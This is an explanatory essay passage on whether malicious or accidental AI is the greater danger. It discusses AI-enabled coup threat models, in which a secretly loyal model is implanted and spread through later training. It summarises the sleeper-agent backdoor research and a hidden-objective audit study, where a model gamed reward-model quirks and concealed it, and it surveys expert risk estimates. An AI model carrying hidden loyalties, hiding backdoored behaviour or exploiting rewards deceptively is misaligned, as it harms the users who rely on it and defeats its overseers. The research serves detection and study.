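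They argue that a coup, like a cruel government, depends today on the consent of soldiers and officials, which a would-be ruler would not need if AI could do their work. A head of state might replace them with AI built openly to obey him. The leaders of an AI company might keep its best systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Or somebody with access to training might give a model a secret loyalty to one person, so that it serves its users well until it has a chance to help that person.

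Secret loyalty is the hardest version to stop because it could spread. If a company uses a disloyal model to help train the next one, the new model could inherit that loyalty. Banks, ministries and eventually armies would then install the new model, believing it was an ordinary product. The plotters' goal is selfish in the strict sense, since they want power and may hope nobody gets hurt.

The plan depends on at least four conditions. AI has to become good enough to replace most of the people a coup requires. Armies and governments have to give it real control. The plotters have to alter the training without their colleagues noticing. The loyalty then has to survive later training and go undetected in everyone's tests. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 6% of the time. But they aren't independent, because an army is more likely to give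 AI control of its weapons if AI is already very good, and a company whose AI does most of the research has fewer employees who might notice the tampering.

Yudkowsky's old doubt about installing goals applies here as well, since a plotter who does it badly might build an AI that takes power and keeps it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* thought that an attempted coup would make this much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't readily use people to control it at the same time. He was responding to the suggestion that a human takeover would reduce the chances of an AI takeover and of no takeover by the same proportion. Suppose that, without any coups, AI would take power in 20 of 100 possible futures and nobody would in the other 80. If ten successful coups were spread proportionally, eight would replace futures in which nobody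 took power and two would replace AI takeovers. The participant expected more than eight to replace futures in which nobody took power.

A counterpoint in the same discussion is that if an AI seized a country on somebody's orders and then handed over power, this would be good evidence that people could make a very capable AI do what they wanted. It would also be evidence that the fear of misspecified goals had been exaggerated, at least for that AI.

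Rivals are another obstacle. If several companies and governments have AIs of similar ability, a plotter's AI faces opponents that can match it and that may serve other people's interests or the law. Secret loyalties are most dangerous when one project is far ahead of the others or when all the important systems descend from the same model. So much depends on the speed of takeoff, as it did in 2003.

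Nobody has publicly documented a commercial model with a secret loyalty of this kind. The closest evidence comes from laboratories where researchers have deliberately given models hidden objectives.

### Models with bad goals, made for study

Some people build AI with bad goals to learn how to detect or remove such goals. The early debate hardly considered this motive. Pistono and Yampolskiy came closest in 2016, when they included unethical safety researchers in their list of people who might build harmful AI. In the real examples, researchers have been more open. They announce what they have done, usually give the model an objective that could do little damage, and keep it away from customers.

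In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. This behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. One kind of training, meant to provoke the bad behaviour and penalise it, seemed to teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

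Anthropic's "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025) tested whether investigators could find a bad goal that someone else had installed. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly seek high scores from the reward model used in its training. They invented quirks for the reward model, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit many of these quirks and to avoid admitting that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits.

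Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, partly by searching the training data and partly by examining the network's internal activity. The fourth failed, because it could only talk to the model, as a customer would. The result is encouraging for audits, though the teams knew there was something to look for. It is less encouraging for detecting secret loyalties, because the people who would install one may also control who sees the training data.

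Yudkowsky and Hibbard had no experiments like these in 2003. The results count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's fourth premise, that builders without deep understanding will not get what they ask for. Nobody fully understands how a large language model works, yet the researchers gave these models a bad objective and got roughly the behaviour they wanted. Harm may also be easier to specify than benevolence. "Put a hole in the code when the year is 2024" is a much simpler instruction than one that captures the full human understanding of morality.

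The premise could still hold, however, because both objectives were narrow and the researchers could check the results in conditions they had chosen. A dictator would need an AI that stayed loyal for years, in untested situations, after it had become more capable than he was. Emergent misalignment is a danger to malicious builders too, since the AI might become hostile to them.

### How researchers weigh intent

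The split between misuse and accident now shapes most official lists of risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, while malfunctions include loss of control. A framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), uses four categories: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. Neither scheme has an obvious place for an army's lawful weapon that works as designed and isn't being misused.

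The largest collection of such lists has equal shares of intended and unintended harm. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could sort 1,480 of them by cause. They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. It was unclear from the documents whether the remaining 30% or so were intentional. An earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), had 1,612 risks and nearly the same split, with 34% intentional and 35% unintentional.

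"Intentional" here covers any risk that is an expected result of pursuing a goal. A company that replaces its staff with AI and expects them to suffer could therefore count, even though their suffering isn't the aim. The repository records separately whether a person or an AI caused the harm, so the label can also apply when an AI deceives its makers to achieve a goal. The share of entries in which a person wants to hurt somebody may therefore be well below 35%.

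Even a perfect count of this kind would not show how likely each danger is, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture the likelihood or severity of the risks. A list of the risks of cars might include theft, bombs, drivers who ram crowds, and crashes. Three of the four entries are intentional, but crashes cause nearly all the deaths. The count also depends on how each document divides its risks. A document that divides fraud into six types adds six entries to the repository, while one that mentions loss of control in a single line adds one. Writers also borrow from earlier lists, so the same risk can be counted more than once.

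Surveys record people's judgements, which are closer to what the old dispute was about. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 73% thought AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful AI with mistaken goals was not among the five scenarios that caused the most concern. However, respondents could express concern about every scenario, and the question didn't separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be.

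AI Impacts held the next round of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was about 18%. The figures can't show whether malice or mistakes are more dangerous, because either a tyrant's AI or a runaway one could cause the outcome in the question. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and the organisers thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

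For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts for separate estimates. The experts rated the risks in their own areas in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The table gives the average chance they assigned to a catastrophe from each cause by late 2030. One column assumes no further precautions against AI, and the other assumes practical, cost-effective ones.

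| Cause of catastrophe | Does somebody intend harm? | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Sometimes | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Sometimes | 18% | 11% |
| Race between developers or states | Usually not | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | No | About 17% | 9% |

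On these figures, deliberate attacks are slightly more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, but the difference is too small to mean much because the uncertainty range for attacks alone runs from 15% to 28%. The definition of "catastrophe" is also broad. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so a cyberattack that ruined several banks and killed nobody could qualify. Forecasting tournaments that counted only events killing at least 800 million people produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same period.

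When the experts chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 24% included the concentration of power. These were the two most common choices, but neither was chosen often enough to show a shared view. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked a more direct question in a much smaller poll of 103 researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28% named economic and political effects. Fewer named misaligned AI.
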